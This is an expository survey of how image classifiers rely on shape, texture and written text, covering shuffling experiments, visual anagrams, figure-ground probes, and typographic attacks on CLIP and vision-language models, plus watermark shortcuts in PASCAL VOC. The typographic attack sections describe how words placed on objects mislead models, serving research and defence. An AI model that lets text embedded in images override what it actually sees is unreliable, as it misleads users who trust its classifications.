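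Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, gave early evidence that CNNs work this way. Their networks classified a teapot with the surface of a golf ball by its texture. They named some silhouettes correctly but could not name glass figurines or outline drawings. These errors suggested that the networks did not distinguish the contour around an object from any other edge. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* describes two ways the group then altered silhouettes that the networks had named correctly. One version scrambled the parts but kept many of the local edges, and the other preserved the global shape. Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks had access to local shape but not global shape.

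### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much classifiers rely on global and local shape in ordinary photographs. To remove global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each piece is about 75 pixels across, often large enough to hold a dog's whole head. To remove local shape as well, they used a 6 × 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels across, so the cuts run through the head.

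They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths fur but preserves strong edges, because the pixels across an edge are too different in colour to count in the average. They removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

To check these alterations, they compared 800 ImageNet photographs before and after. They used two measures of texture, the variation in brightness within small windows and the share of the picture's energy in fine detail, and two of shape, which compared edges and brightness gradients. An unaltered picture scores 1 on all four. The bilateral filter lowered the average texture score to 0.52 and the shape score to 0.80. Gaussian blur, a simpler kind of smoothing, removed more texture (0.35) but also more shape (0.66). The 6 × 6 shuffle lowered the shape score to 0.18 and left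 the texture score at 1.00.

Twenty people then classified 800 photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories, and each person saw only one version of each photograph. Each picture appeared only briefly, as in the 2018 conflict experiment, but people chose from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons, because Burgert and colleagues suspected that the icons, which showed outlines, had nudged people towards shape. There was also a "not clear" button. This table gives the share of their original accuracy that people and a selection of the models kept:

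| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet, a CNN | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

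The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. The finer shuffle, which removes local shape, also destroys the overall arrangement, so the effect of losing local shape is the further drop from 83% to 28%. Modern training more than doubled the ResNet-50's score without local shape, with no change to its architecture. But it doesn't always help. EfficientNet had extra training data and still kept only 24%. CLIP came closest to people overall.

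Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture, but they don't claim that this holds for every task. The ResNet-50 they trained on medical images differed most from the networks trained on everyday photographs when they removed colour. The one they trained on satellite and aerial images differed most when they removed texture, which makes sense for classes such as fields and residential areas.

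### Problems with shuffling

The comparison between shape and texture was uneven because, by the group's own measures, the filter removed about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle removed more than four fifths of the shape. Jiang and colleagues found this weakness in removal tests.

Shuffling also creates false edges where unrelated pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues tested their effect by copying thin strips from the seams of a shuffled picture onto the original, which added a visible grid but left every piece in place. With a 4 × 4 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 81% of its accuracy with the strips and 55% after a real shuffle. With an 8 × 8 grid, it kept 54% and 7%. The seams don't explain the whole loss, as the group says, but they could account for up to half of it. For the ResNet-50 with modern training, they could explain most of the loss on the 4 × 4 grid, where it kept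 87% with the strips and 84% after shuffling. The strips also cover small stretches of real contour, so the test doesn't completely isolate the effect of the false edges.

Shuffling breaks up large patterns as well as outlines. The broad stripes on a sofa, for example, may be wider than a 37-pixel piece. The texture score of 1.00 cannot rule out this disruption, because both texture measures capture only fine detail. Both are also capped at 1, so extra detail from the seams could not raise the score further.

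Burgert and colleagues mostly picked photographs that a trained ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence, which favoured that network, and added others by hand for aeroplanes, knives and ovens. Such photographs may contain several strong cues, so that losing one does little harm. On the full ImageNet test, which has 1,000 classes, the network kept 62% of its accuracy in the average class without texture and 24% without local shape. Texture therefore mattered more than it had with the selected photographs, although the finer distinctions between 1,000 classes may explain part of the difference. Losing local shape did more harm than losing texture in 88% of classes. The exceptions included zebra, corn and stone wall, which depended unusually little on local shape.

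Scoring affected the comparison with people. A model was marked correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5, whereas people clicked a name. When the group instead accepted the model's most probable category, accuracy without local shape rose from 28% to 36% for the standard ResNet-50 and from 65% to 75% for ConvNeXtV2, almost the human figure.

The test shows that a standard ResNet-50 needs more than small, scattered patches of surface. It handles pieces 75 pixels across but mostly fails with pieces half that width. It is less certain whether it fails because the object's parts are lost or because its coarser texture is. The result also suggests another reading of the 2018 conflict pictures. Their "texture" included pieces of contour, and Burgert and colleagues think the networks' texture answers may have come from local shape.

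### The same pieces in a different order

People lost only 3.5% of their accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle, because a dog's head is usually enough to identify a dog. A model's small loss after the same shuffle therefore doesn't show that it cannot use global shape. Testing that ability requires pictures in which the parts alone aren't enough to identify the object.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made such pictures in pairs. The two pictures in each pair consist of the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other.

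They produced the pairs with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a text prompt. At every step, the model made one prediction for the current picture with a wolf prompt and another for the rearranged picture with an elephant prompt. The program moved the pieces of the second prediction back to their original places and added the two predictions. Each step therefore made the picture look more like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

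A model that judges the pieces separately cannot name both pictures. Suppose that its score for class $k$ is a sum over the pieces $p_1,\dots,p_{16}$:

$$h_k(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{16} g_k(p_i)$$

Changing the order of the pieces doesn't change the sum, so the model gives the same answer twice and is wrong at least once. The Configural Shape Score therefore counts a pair only if the model $f$ names both pictures correctly. For $N$ pairs,

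$$\text{CSS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)}\ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. There are 72 pairs and nine animals, so random guessing scores 1/81, or about 1.2%.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models, including these:

| Model | Trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
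|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33 × 33 patches | Labelled images | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Labelled images | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer | Images alone | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, a relative of CLIP | Images with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |

A standard ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The best models, which were transformers trained with captions or on images alone, approached the human score. ViT-B/16 and SigLIP are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, yet SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs. This comparison is imperfect because SigLIP chose among text descriptions, while the other models used ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But EVA-CLIP, another model trained with captions, also scored 77.8% using the ImageNet classes. The pictures imitate black paint on a grey background, so some models may also have benefited from seeing more paintings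 in training.

A model might use clues at the seams, where pieces meet in each arrangement. This is unlikely to work for very small clues, since BagNets' windows cross the seams and the models still scored only between 1.4% and 5.5%. But a larger window could cover two or three neighbouring pieces, and the join between a head and a neck may be enough to identify some animals. A high score therefore shows that the model uses relations between parts, but not necessarily the whole outline.

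Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention in two transformers to see whether nearby or distant relations mattered. DINOv2 divides a picture into a 16 × 16 grid. Its score fell sharply when the researchers limited each square's attention to neighbours within one or two steps, especially when they did this in the middle layers. The score hardly changed when they blocked those neighbours and left only the distant squares. Attention over longer distances was therefore necessary for DINOv2's success. The supervised ViT-B/16, which had a much lower score to begin with, depended on it less.

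Across the 86 models, the correlation between the anagram score and shape bias was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on repainted pictures and adversarial training both raise shape bias, but they raised the anagram score little or not at all.

The conflict pictures are part of the reason. Style transfer covers the background with texture as well as the object, so a cat with elephant skin also stands in front of elephant skin. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models on a version that leaves the texture only inside the object. Without retraining or any change to the objects' shapes, shape bias rose consistently across the models, by about as much as training on repainted pictures raises it on the original test. Some of the apparent preference for an object's texture therefore came from texture outside the object. The increase doesn't measure the effect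 of the background texture alone, because masking probably also makes the outline easier to see.

### Telling the object from its surroundings

To use an object's outline, a model must first represent which side of each contour the object is on. Psychologists call the object the figure and its surroundings the ground. Baker and colleagues doubted that the CNNs of 2018 made this distinction, but many vision transformers encode it.

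*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports tests of 25 models. The researchers trained linear probes on each model's activations to label the patches of a photograph as figure or ground, then applied the probes to altered pictures without retraining them. In the first test, they kept the outlines but filled the object and background with random textures or colours. If the probes had depended on texture, their accuracy would have fallen sharply. It fell only from 97.0% to 96.6% for a large version of CLIP, and rose from 98.1% to 98.6% for BEiT-3-L, the best model in this test. Accuracy for the weakest model, FlexiViT-B, fell from 95.8% to 85.8%.

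These figures are less impressive than they look. A simple rule that picks out the object by the size of its region, with no model at all, got 94.4% on the retextured pictures. The researchers therefore made abstract pictures in which size and position gave much less help:

| Property of the figure | Best probe | CLIP, large version | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounded by the other region | 98.6% | 96.1% | 72.1% |
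| Convex edge, bulging outwards | 73.0% | 68.5% | 55.0% |
| Parallel edges | 65.2% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| Symmetrical edges | 56.7% | 52.8% | 52.3% |

The evidence is strong for surroundedness and moderate for convexity. The size rule does nearly as well as the best probe on parallel edges, and most models are close to chance on symmetry. The best of the new probes trained directly on the symmetrical pictures reached 82%, so some models encode symmetry without treating the symmetrical region as the figure.

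These results concern the layout of regions and contours. Surroundedness is global in the sense that one short stretch of edge doesn't reveal it, but a model can tell that a blob is surrounded without knowing whether it is a bear or a boat. The probes also measure only what information a model encodes, and the researchers say their method cannot show how that information affects the model's other abilities. Intervening on the model's computations could show this. In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) use this approach to study the preference for convex regions in BEiT, a transformer trained to fill in missing patches.

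The pictures used to train a model influence whether it favours local or global structure when the two conflict. *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (2026) describes a test in which a masked autoencoder, another model that fills in missing patches, had to complete a partly hidden cross. Continuing the visible edges gives a straight boundary (the local solution), while symmetry calls for another arm (the global solution). The original model came closer to adding the arm. After further training on texforms, synthetic pictures that keep some of an object's texture and coarse form but are hard to recognise, it drew the straight boundary. Its average squared error was then 0.007 against the local solution and 0.247 against the global one. Further training on natural pictures did not reverse the preference for adding the arm. The experiment tested how the model completes shapes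 and did not test how it names them.

### Silhouettes again

Many later models have also scored higher than people at recognising silhouettes, overturning one of the early results. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on 80 of the filled silhouettes from the 2018 study and compared their accuracy with that of the ten people who took part in that study. People were right 71.9% of the time, and 34 of the models did better. CLIP got 75.0%, SigLIP 83.8% and GPT-5.4-Pro, the most accurate, 85.1%. With only 80 pictures, the margin of error is around nine percentage points either way, so many of the differences between models are uncertain.

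Even ResNet-50 scored 73.8%, although CNNs had done far worse than people on the same kind of picture in 2018. The procedure explains at least part of the difference. Athreya and Malladi averaged each image encoder's vectors for the other silhouettes in a category and assigned each test picture to the category with the nearest average, rather than using the encoder's usual ImageNet answers. This measures what the encoder's vectors contain when example silhouettes are available. Models that answer in words, such as GPT-5.4-Pro, had no examples and chose from a list of names.

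Athreya and Malladi also asked whether the models failed on the same pictures as people. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of pictures by chance, so raw agreement says little. They corrected for this with

$$\kappa=\frac{c_\text{obs}-c_\text{exp}}{1-c_\text{exp}}$$

where $c_\text{obs}$ is the observed agreement about right and wrong answers and $c_\text{exp}$ is the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of people averaged 0.489. CLIP came close with 0.453, while SigLIP, despite its higher accuracy, reached only 0.365 and ResNet-50 0.315. Four models matched or exceeded the human average, led by Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.589. Most of the accurate models thus found different silhouettes difficult from those that people did, which suggests that they used the outlines differently.

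Masked autoencoders can separate an object from its background without reliably recognising its shape. A base-sized version identified only 38.8% of the silhouettes, but in the figure-ground study, probes on a model of the same type and size correctly labelled 95.9% of patches as object or background, even with random textures.

Athreya and Malladi describe the silhouette task as a test of global shape. A filled silhouette removes colour and surface texture but keeps distinctive local parts, such as a trunk or a beak, so high accuracy shows only that a model can use shape of some kind. To find out whether the model uses how the parts are arranged, an experimenter would have to scramble the parts of the silhouettes, as Baker and colleagues did, or use anagrams.

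## Written words placed on objects

A typographic attack leaves an object unchanged and adds a word that names something else. The conflict is cleaner than with elephant skin on a cat, because a word on a slip of paper can sit beside an object without changing its outline or surface. The attack works on CLIP because CLIP can read, although its training included no separate reading task. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, who developed the model, with first noticing that it could read.

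Goh and colleagues examined CLIP's neurons, which are single units of the network whose output rises for some inputs and not for others. Some neurons responded both to a thing and to its written name. One was active for pictures of Spider-Man and for the word "spider", and another responded to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". The Decoder reported that a picture of a poodle with dollar signs across it activated this finance neuron, and CLIP labelled the dog a piggy bank. CLIP also labelled a dog a pizza when the word "pizza" was in the picture, and an apple an iPod when it had a handwritten note reading "iPod".

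One picture in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* shows a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5%, "weasel" 0.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. These probabilities make the gap look larger than it is. CLIP multiplies its cosines by about 100 before the softmax, so the two cosines differ by only

$$\frac{\ln(95.5/0.2)}{100}\approx 0.06$$

Measuring how often the attack works requires many objects, rather than a few striking pictures, and words chosen without looking at the model's answers. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,162 photographs. The models it tested included RN50x4, the version of CLIP that Goh and colleagues had studied, according to The Decoder. The model had to choose between the object's name and another word. It chose the object's name 98.2% of the time when a note beside the object was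 blank, and 32.9% of the time when the note showed the other word.

### Picture-word interference

Psychologists have studied the same conflict in people since the 1970s, and call it picture-word interference. People take longer to categorise a picture when a conflicting word appears on it, and the delay is greater when the word is close in meaning to the picture. "Cat" on a picture of a dog should therefore slow people down more than "chair" would. According to most theories, the picture and the word both activate meanings in a common store, and the person then has to select one as the answer, which is harder when the meanings are close. Researchers still disagree about the stage at which the interference happens.

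Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-Biased Image Classification*, adapted the task for CLIP. They used 274 pictures from neuroscience experiments and 150 words, of which 12 were broad categories such as "animal" and 138 were ordinary names such as "dog". They put every word on every picture, for a total of 41,100 combinations. The words were centred, in red letters with a white border, and small enough to leave most of the object visible. CLIP then classified each image using either the 12 broad labels or the 138 ordinary ones, and the researchers counted how often adding a word changed its answer.

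| Word on the picture | Labels on offer | Answers that changed | Changed answers that fitted the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Broad | 92.8% | 99.3% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 74.0% | 93.5% |
| Broad | Ordinary | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Ordinary | Broad | 28.3% | 36.3% |

Their first finding is that words change CLIP's answers even when no label repeats the word, as the lower half of the table shows. Some of this effect has nothing to do with reading. Lemesle and colleagues also tried meaningless strings, and "mzwxnmsczp" changed 18.3% of the answers, while the pronounceable inventions "atipol" and "alipil" changed 26.6% and 28.5%, and the real word "animal" changed 57.7%. Red letters across the middle of a picture evidently disturb CLIP whatever they spell, and this could account for much of the 28.3% and 41.2%. But CLIP did use some of the words' meaning. Of the changed answers, 36.3% fitted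 the word, compared with the one in twelve or so expected if CLIP had picked at random among the 12 broad labels.

The researchers also found that a word's relation to the picture had no visible effect on whether it changed CLIP's answer. They measured how close each word was in meaning to CLIP's original answer using Word2Vec, a program that gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. The similarities were distributed in much the same way whether or not the answer had changed. Similarity in spelling made no difference either. CLIP's confidence was a better predictor, since words changed its answer more often when the original answer had a low probability.

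For the third finding, Lemesle and colleagues compared the image vectors of 156 pictures pair by pair, with and without an added word. Adding a word made all the vectors more alike, but the original grouping into faces, animals, objects and so on remained visible. The result was similar for "animal" and "person". If the word "animal" affected the image vector as a visible animal does, it should have selectively changed how pictures of animals related to the others. The researchers conclude that CLIP's image encoder represents written words separately from the things they name.

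This result is compatible with the neuron that responds to both Spider-Man and "spider", because a few neurons can respond to both pictures and words while most of the vector differs. The way CLIP answers also requires little overlap. To be labelled a dog, a picture of a dog and the written word "dog" both have to be similar to the sentence "a photo of a dog". Their image vectors can each have a cosine of 0.3 with the sentence's vector and have nothing else in common. "Separately" is therefore too strong if it means that the picture and the word are unconnected, since both lead to the same label.

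CLIP differs from people mainly in that a word related to the object misleads it no more than an unrelated one. If CLIP confused the word with the object, as theories of human interference propose, "cat" should mislead it about a dog more than "chair" does. But "chair" works about as well, which suggests that the word misleads CLIP by matching a label, whatever the object is. An attacker therefore doesn't need a word related to the object.

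The comparison with people has limits. People slow down, whereas CLIP takes the same time for every picture and can only change its answer. When 92.8% of answers change, a related word can change few more, although it could have changed many more in the two conditions with mixed levels. Because the researchers paired every word with every picture, most pairs were unrelated, so an effect confined to a few very close pairs could have been missed.

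### The same object with and without the word

Lettering in the centre of a picture can cover part of the object. Westerhoff and colleagues avoided this by writing each word on a sticky note and placing the note next to the object. Nine people took the photographs with nine phones, indoors and outdoors. The dataset has 660 kinds of object and 206 words, including some that matter to a self-driving car, such as "pedestrian".

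SCAM also includes two edited versions of each photograph. One has the writing painted over in the colour of the note, which leaves the note blank. The other has the word put back in a standard digital font. Comparing the original photograph with the blank-note version isolates the effect of the writing, because the object, the background and the note stay the same. This makes SCAM a direct test of the invariance condition for embedded text.

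For each contrastive model, they compared the image vector with two text vectors, one for the object's name and one for the word on the note. Guessing would score 50%, so a score below 50% means that the word beat the object more often than not. These are some of the 99 models:

| Model and training data | Blank note | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x64, OpenAI's data | 99.0% | 32.0% | 31.8% |
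| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, OpenAI's data | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data | 97.6% | 39.7% | 20.2% |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI's data | 96.5% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| ViT-B/16, CommonPool filtered by text | 98.4% | 91.8% | 85.1% |

On average, the handwritten word lowered the 99 models' accuracy by about 26 percentage points, and the digital word lowered it by about 36. The handwritten word hardly affected the thirteen models trained on small or medium-sized data pools, probably because they had learned to read poorly or not at all. Six of the thirteen were also weak at naming objects, scoring between 73% and 76% on the blank notes. Without these thirteen models, the average drop for handwriting is about 30 points.

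OpenAI's original models had the largest losses, whatever their size. RN50x64 lost 67 points, more than any other model. Across all 99 models, Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable link between size and losses. Training data mattered far more. With the handwritten word, the same architecture, ViT-B/16, scored anywhere from 39.7% to 91.8% depending on the images and captions it was trained on. Part of this range may be due to differences in how often captions repeat the words in an image. The weakness can also pass from one model to another through data filtering. A ViT-B/16 trained on an unfiltered pool scored 88.7%, but one trained on the pairs from that pool whose image and caption OpenAI's CLIP had rated as highly similar scored 71.2%.

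Vision transformers that cut the picture into smaller patches tend to be more vulnerable, according to Westerhoff and colleagues. Their main comparison mixes patch size with model size, but their full results allow a cleaner comparison between ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which differ mainly in patch width (32 versus 16 pixels). Both models were trained separately on each of six datasets. The model with smaller patches did worse by 6 to 21 points with five of the datasets, and better by about 5 points with LAION-400M. Smaller patches may make letters easier to read.

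SigLIP models generally did well, and those trained on Google's WebLI dataset scored 81% to 90%. SigLIP's loss, which judges each image-text pair on its own, might explain the difference from CLIP, but the evidence is mixed. When SigLIP and CLIP models were trained on the same data, SigLIP led by 12 points at the larger size but only 1 point at the smaller.

Accuracy also fell as the note took up more of the picture. Digital words lowered accuracy more than handwritten ones, which matters for other studies because most of them add words by computer. Among models that were right on over 90% of the pictures with blank notes, the average model was misled by both versions of 341 pictures, only the digital version of another 154, and only the handwritten version of another 18. This partly supports Westerhoff and colleagues' description of digital words as a reliable stand-in for real ones. Tests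 with digital words find nearly all the pictures on which handwriting misleads models, but they overstate how often contrastive models fail.

### Colour words and nonsense words

The word and the object in SCAM differ in size, position and much else. The Stroop test, from 1935, puts a word and a colour in the same letters. People asked to name the ink colour are slower and make more mistakes when the word RED is in blue ink than when the word and ink match. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, gave this test to CLIP and SigLIP-2, a newer version of SigLIP. The test concerns colours, not objects, but it allows much finer control over the word.

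The test pictures showed ten colour words, each in ten inks, so word and ink conflicted in 90 of them. Each model had to choose among ten sentences of the form "The text says red" and, separately, among ten of the form "The text is written in red color". CLIP picked the right word for 97.8% of the conflicting pictures and the right ink for 20.0%. SigLIP-2 got every word right but only 5.6% of the inks, below the 10% expected from guessing. On a set of 23,338 pictures with varied backgrounds and brightness, CLIP identified 99.5% of the words and 15.9% of the inks.

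CLIP can recognise the ink colour when there is no legible word. It named the ink colour in 12.2% of its answers when the contrast between letters and background was high, 16.7% when it was medium and 32.2% when it was low. The share reached 100% when the letters were the same colour as the background and therefore illegible. The word also had less effect on CLIP's answers when the letters were so large that they ran off the picture. SigLIP-2's preference for the word didn't change with the size or thickness of the letters, and it varied irregularly with contrast.

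Teker and colleagues then replaced the colour words with scrambled near-words such as GRIV and BLIR. CLIP named the ink colour in 77.8% of 500 pictures. In another 9.8%, its answer matched both the ink and the colour that the near-word resembled, so it could have come from either cue. In only 5.6% did CLIP name the resembling colour instead of the ink colour, as when it answered "green" for GRIV in red ink. Letters that don't spell a colour word therefore don't distract CLIP much from the ink.

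The last control used one invented word, "zarp", in all ten inks. This time the researchers also added "zarp" to the list of possible colours, and CLIP chose it every time. Zarp is as meaningless as GRIV, but only zarp was among the labels. This supports the interpretation that CLIP chose the written word in the picture-word tests because it matched a label. It also shows that a word can override the ink colour without having a meaning.

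To find out why written words outweigh ink colour in CLIP, Teker and colleagues edited its image vectors. They averaged the vectors of pictures that share a word or an ink colour. To swap a word, they subtracted the average for RED, say, from a picture's vector and added the average for BLUE. The edited vector was always closer to the sentence with the new word than to the one with the old word. Swapping ink colours worked in only 36.7% of cases. The averages for words were also about twice as long as those for inks and less similar to one another, so written colour words make a larger and more distinct contribution to the vector than ink does. These results don't show whether the same holds for words and objects. Objects may well contribute more than ink, since ink colour matters little to most captions.

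Words also have a smaller advantage in more natural pictures. In a few realistic generated images where word and colour conflicted, CLIP followed the word on a red "EXIT" sign but the colour of a green "STOP" sign.

### Models that answer in words

Researchers can ask models that answer in words about an object directly. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested two such models on 500 ImageNet photographs. They printed the name of a randomly chosen wrong class on each photograph and asked the model to pick the right answer from a list. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 35.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 97.8% to 66.4% for InstructBLIP. On a set of 5,000 photographs, it fell to 45.4% and 65.6%, respectively.

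Cheng and colleagues also varied the lettering. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 81.2% when the letters were 3 pixels high, 47.6% at 9 pixels and 40.0% at 15. InstructBLIP's accuracy barely changed with letters of up to 9 pixels, then fell to 62.2% at 15. Words in the corners lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy less than words near the centre, where the object usually is. The colour of the letters had a smaller effect on LLaVA-1.5, though dark orange and dark yellow lowered its accuracy less than white.

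Westerhoff and colleagues tested twelve such systems on SCAM. They asked "What entity is depicted in the image?" and gave the object's name and the word on the note as options (a) and (b).

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with Llama 3, 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
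| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The three LLaVA models share an image encoder, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, which scored 33.9% when it classified the same photographs on its own. With the 34-billion-parameter language model attached, it scored 84.9%. The encoder must therefore have kept enough information to identify the object in pictures where CLIP's own procedure returns the written word. However, LLaVA receives the encoder's activations for separate patches of the image, not the single vector that CLIP compares with its labels, so the result does not show whether that information survives in the vector.

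Within a family, a larger language model usually helped, but Gemma 3 did worse with 12 billion parameters than with 4 billion (58.1%). Llama 3.2 Vision is the largest open model in the table but not the best. In the one attempt to use a sturdier encoder, Westerhoff and colleagues trained a LLaVA model around one that lost only 25 points on its own, compared with 65 for the usual encoder, but the new LLaVA did no better on SCAM. The most accurate systems in the comparison date from 2024 and 2025, so the table is weak evidence of how often the leading models of late 2026 fail.

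Changing the prompt has had uneven effects. Telling models not to be fooled by typographic attacks left the SCAM results largely unchanged. Cheng and colleagues asked for a description of the image before the answer, which raised InstructBLIP's accuracy on mislabelled objects from 66.4% to 87.2%. In the Stroop study, Qwen2-VL named the ink colour in 31.1% of conflicting pictures when told to ignore the word, but in 60.0% when a shorter question asked only for the ink colour. Across nine wordings of that question, the figure ranged from 24% to 97%. As with shape and texture, one prompt isn't enough to establish which cue a generative model relies on more.

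### Whether the test is fair to CLIP

The caption "a photo of an iPod" is not plainly false if the word "iPod" appears in the photograph. Someone captioning that photograph may well mention the word, and CLIP's training rewards matching photographs with their captions. On this view, the experimenter asked an ambiguous question and marked a defensible answer as wrong.

Cheng and colleagues support this objection with an experiment. For a cat with the word "dog" on it, the usual options are "an image of a cat" and "an image of a dog". They added two longer options, a cat with the word "dog" written on it and a dog with the word "dog" written on it. On 500 photographs, this improved the accuracy of a base-sized CLIP by 30% and of a large one by 58%. They conclude that the problem is options that contain too little information, not a flaw in CLIP itself.

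A small calculation shows what the longer options do. Suppose that a sentence earns $a$ points for naming the visible object and $b$ points for naming the visible word. This is a simplification, since CLIP doesn't literally add up points. The scores for the cat with "dog" on it are then:

| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| A cat | $a$ |
| A dog | $b$ |
| A cat with the word "dog" | $a+b$ |
| A dog with the word "dog" | $b$ |

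With the two short options, CLIP answers "dog" whenever $b$ is greater than $a$. With all four, a cat with the word "dog" scores highest as long as $a$ and $b$ are both above zero, however small $a$ is. The longer options give the word's points to both animals, so the word no longer favours either one. The experiment shows that the image vector contains information about the cat, but not that CLIP has understood the question better, because a model that merely matches words would also improve.

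Lemesle and colleagues had already separated these two explanations. They kept the 138 ordinary labels and ordinary words but changed the sentence around the label. With "a photo of a X", 74.0% of the answers changed when a word appeared on the picture. "A red word label over a picture of a X" makes clear to an English reader that X is the object, yet 66.2% of the answers still changed. The figure fell much further, to 34.9%, only when the sentence also named the particular word on the picture. As the calculation predicts, including the printed word in every label's sentence helped CLIP much more than clearing up the ambiguity did.

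Much of the remaining 34.9% may come from the general disturbance that meaningless letters also cause, rather than from reading. With the same kind of sentence, 35.3% of answers changed when the word on the picture was too broad to match any of the ordinary labels.

The Stroop results are also evidence against ambiguity as the explanation. "The text is written in red color" refers to the ink and can't reasonably mean that the text says "red", but CLIP chose the sentence that matched the written word. The sentence also has no sensible reading when the color is given as "zarp", which isn't a color.

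The objection does refute the claim that CLIP fails to represent the apple behind the "iPod" note, since CLIP can identify the apple when given the right set of options. But writing those options requires already knowing the text on the note. A shop sorting photographs into 1,000 kinds of product would first have to read the text in each photograph and include it in all 1,000 sentences describing the options. Cheng and colleagues tested only the true name against the printed name, so their experiment doesn't establish how well this would work with a full list, where the model would have to distinguish the apple from 999 other products on visual evidence alone.

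The ambiguity explains why classifiers fail under the ordinary procedure, which uses one short sentence per class. But the list of labels makes the task clear to the person who wrote it, and a classifier that changes its answer from "apple" to "iPod" because of a note still fails the invariance condition. Ambiguity is an even weaker excuse for the generative models, which were asked directly what the image depicts. LLaVA with Llama 3 still chose the word on the note in about three out of five photographs, while GPT-4o, given the same question and the same two options, chose it in about one out of thirty.

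## How text becomes tied to labels in training data

A model can learn to tie writing to a label without captions or any ability to read. If most of the training pictures that contain a certain mark belong to one class, the mark helps to predict that class, and a classifier can learn it like any other pattern. This happened in two widely used collections of labelled photographs.

### Source tags on horse photographs

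Researchers used PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs of objects from 20 classes, as a benchmark for years. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on it. (Clever Hans was a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its examiner's body language.) One classifier was a deep network trained on ImageNet and then on PASCAL photographs. The other used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises small patches in several areas of the picture and passes the summaries to a linear classifier.

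The deep network and the older Fisher vector classifier were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%. Average precision is 100% when a model ranks every picture with a horse above every picture without one. The Fisher vector classifier was far behind on many other classes, including dogs, where it scored 42.3% against the deep network's 76.2%.

To see what each classifier used, the researchers made heatmaps by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the score for "horse" and works backwards through the model, dividing each unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it. Every pixel $p$ ends up with a relevance $R_p$, and the relevances add up to the score:

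$$\sum_p R_p=f(x)$$

The deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's often highlighted the bottom left corner, where a small tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, in both the training and test sets. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that a program had collected the pictures from Flickr, where horse photographs very often had copyright marks.

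A heatmap only suggests that a model depends on something, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's answer stayed the same. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. Across the test set, the Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the deep network's detection rate differed little between the two.

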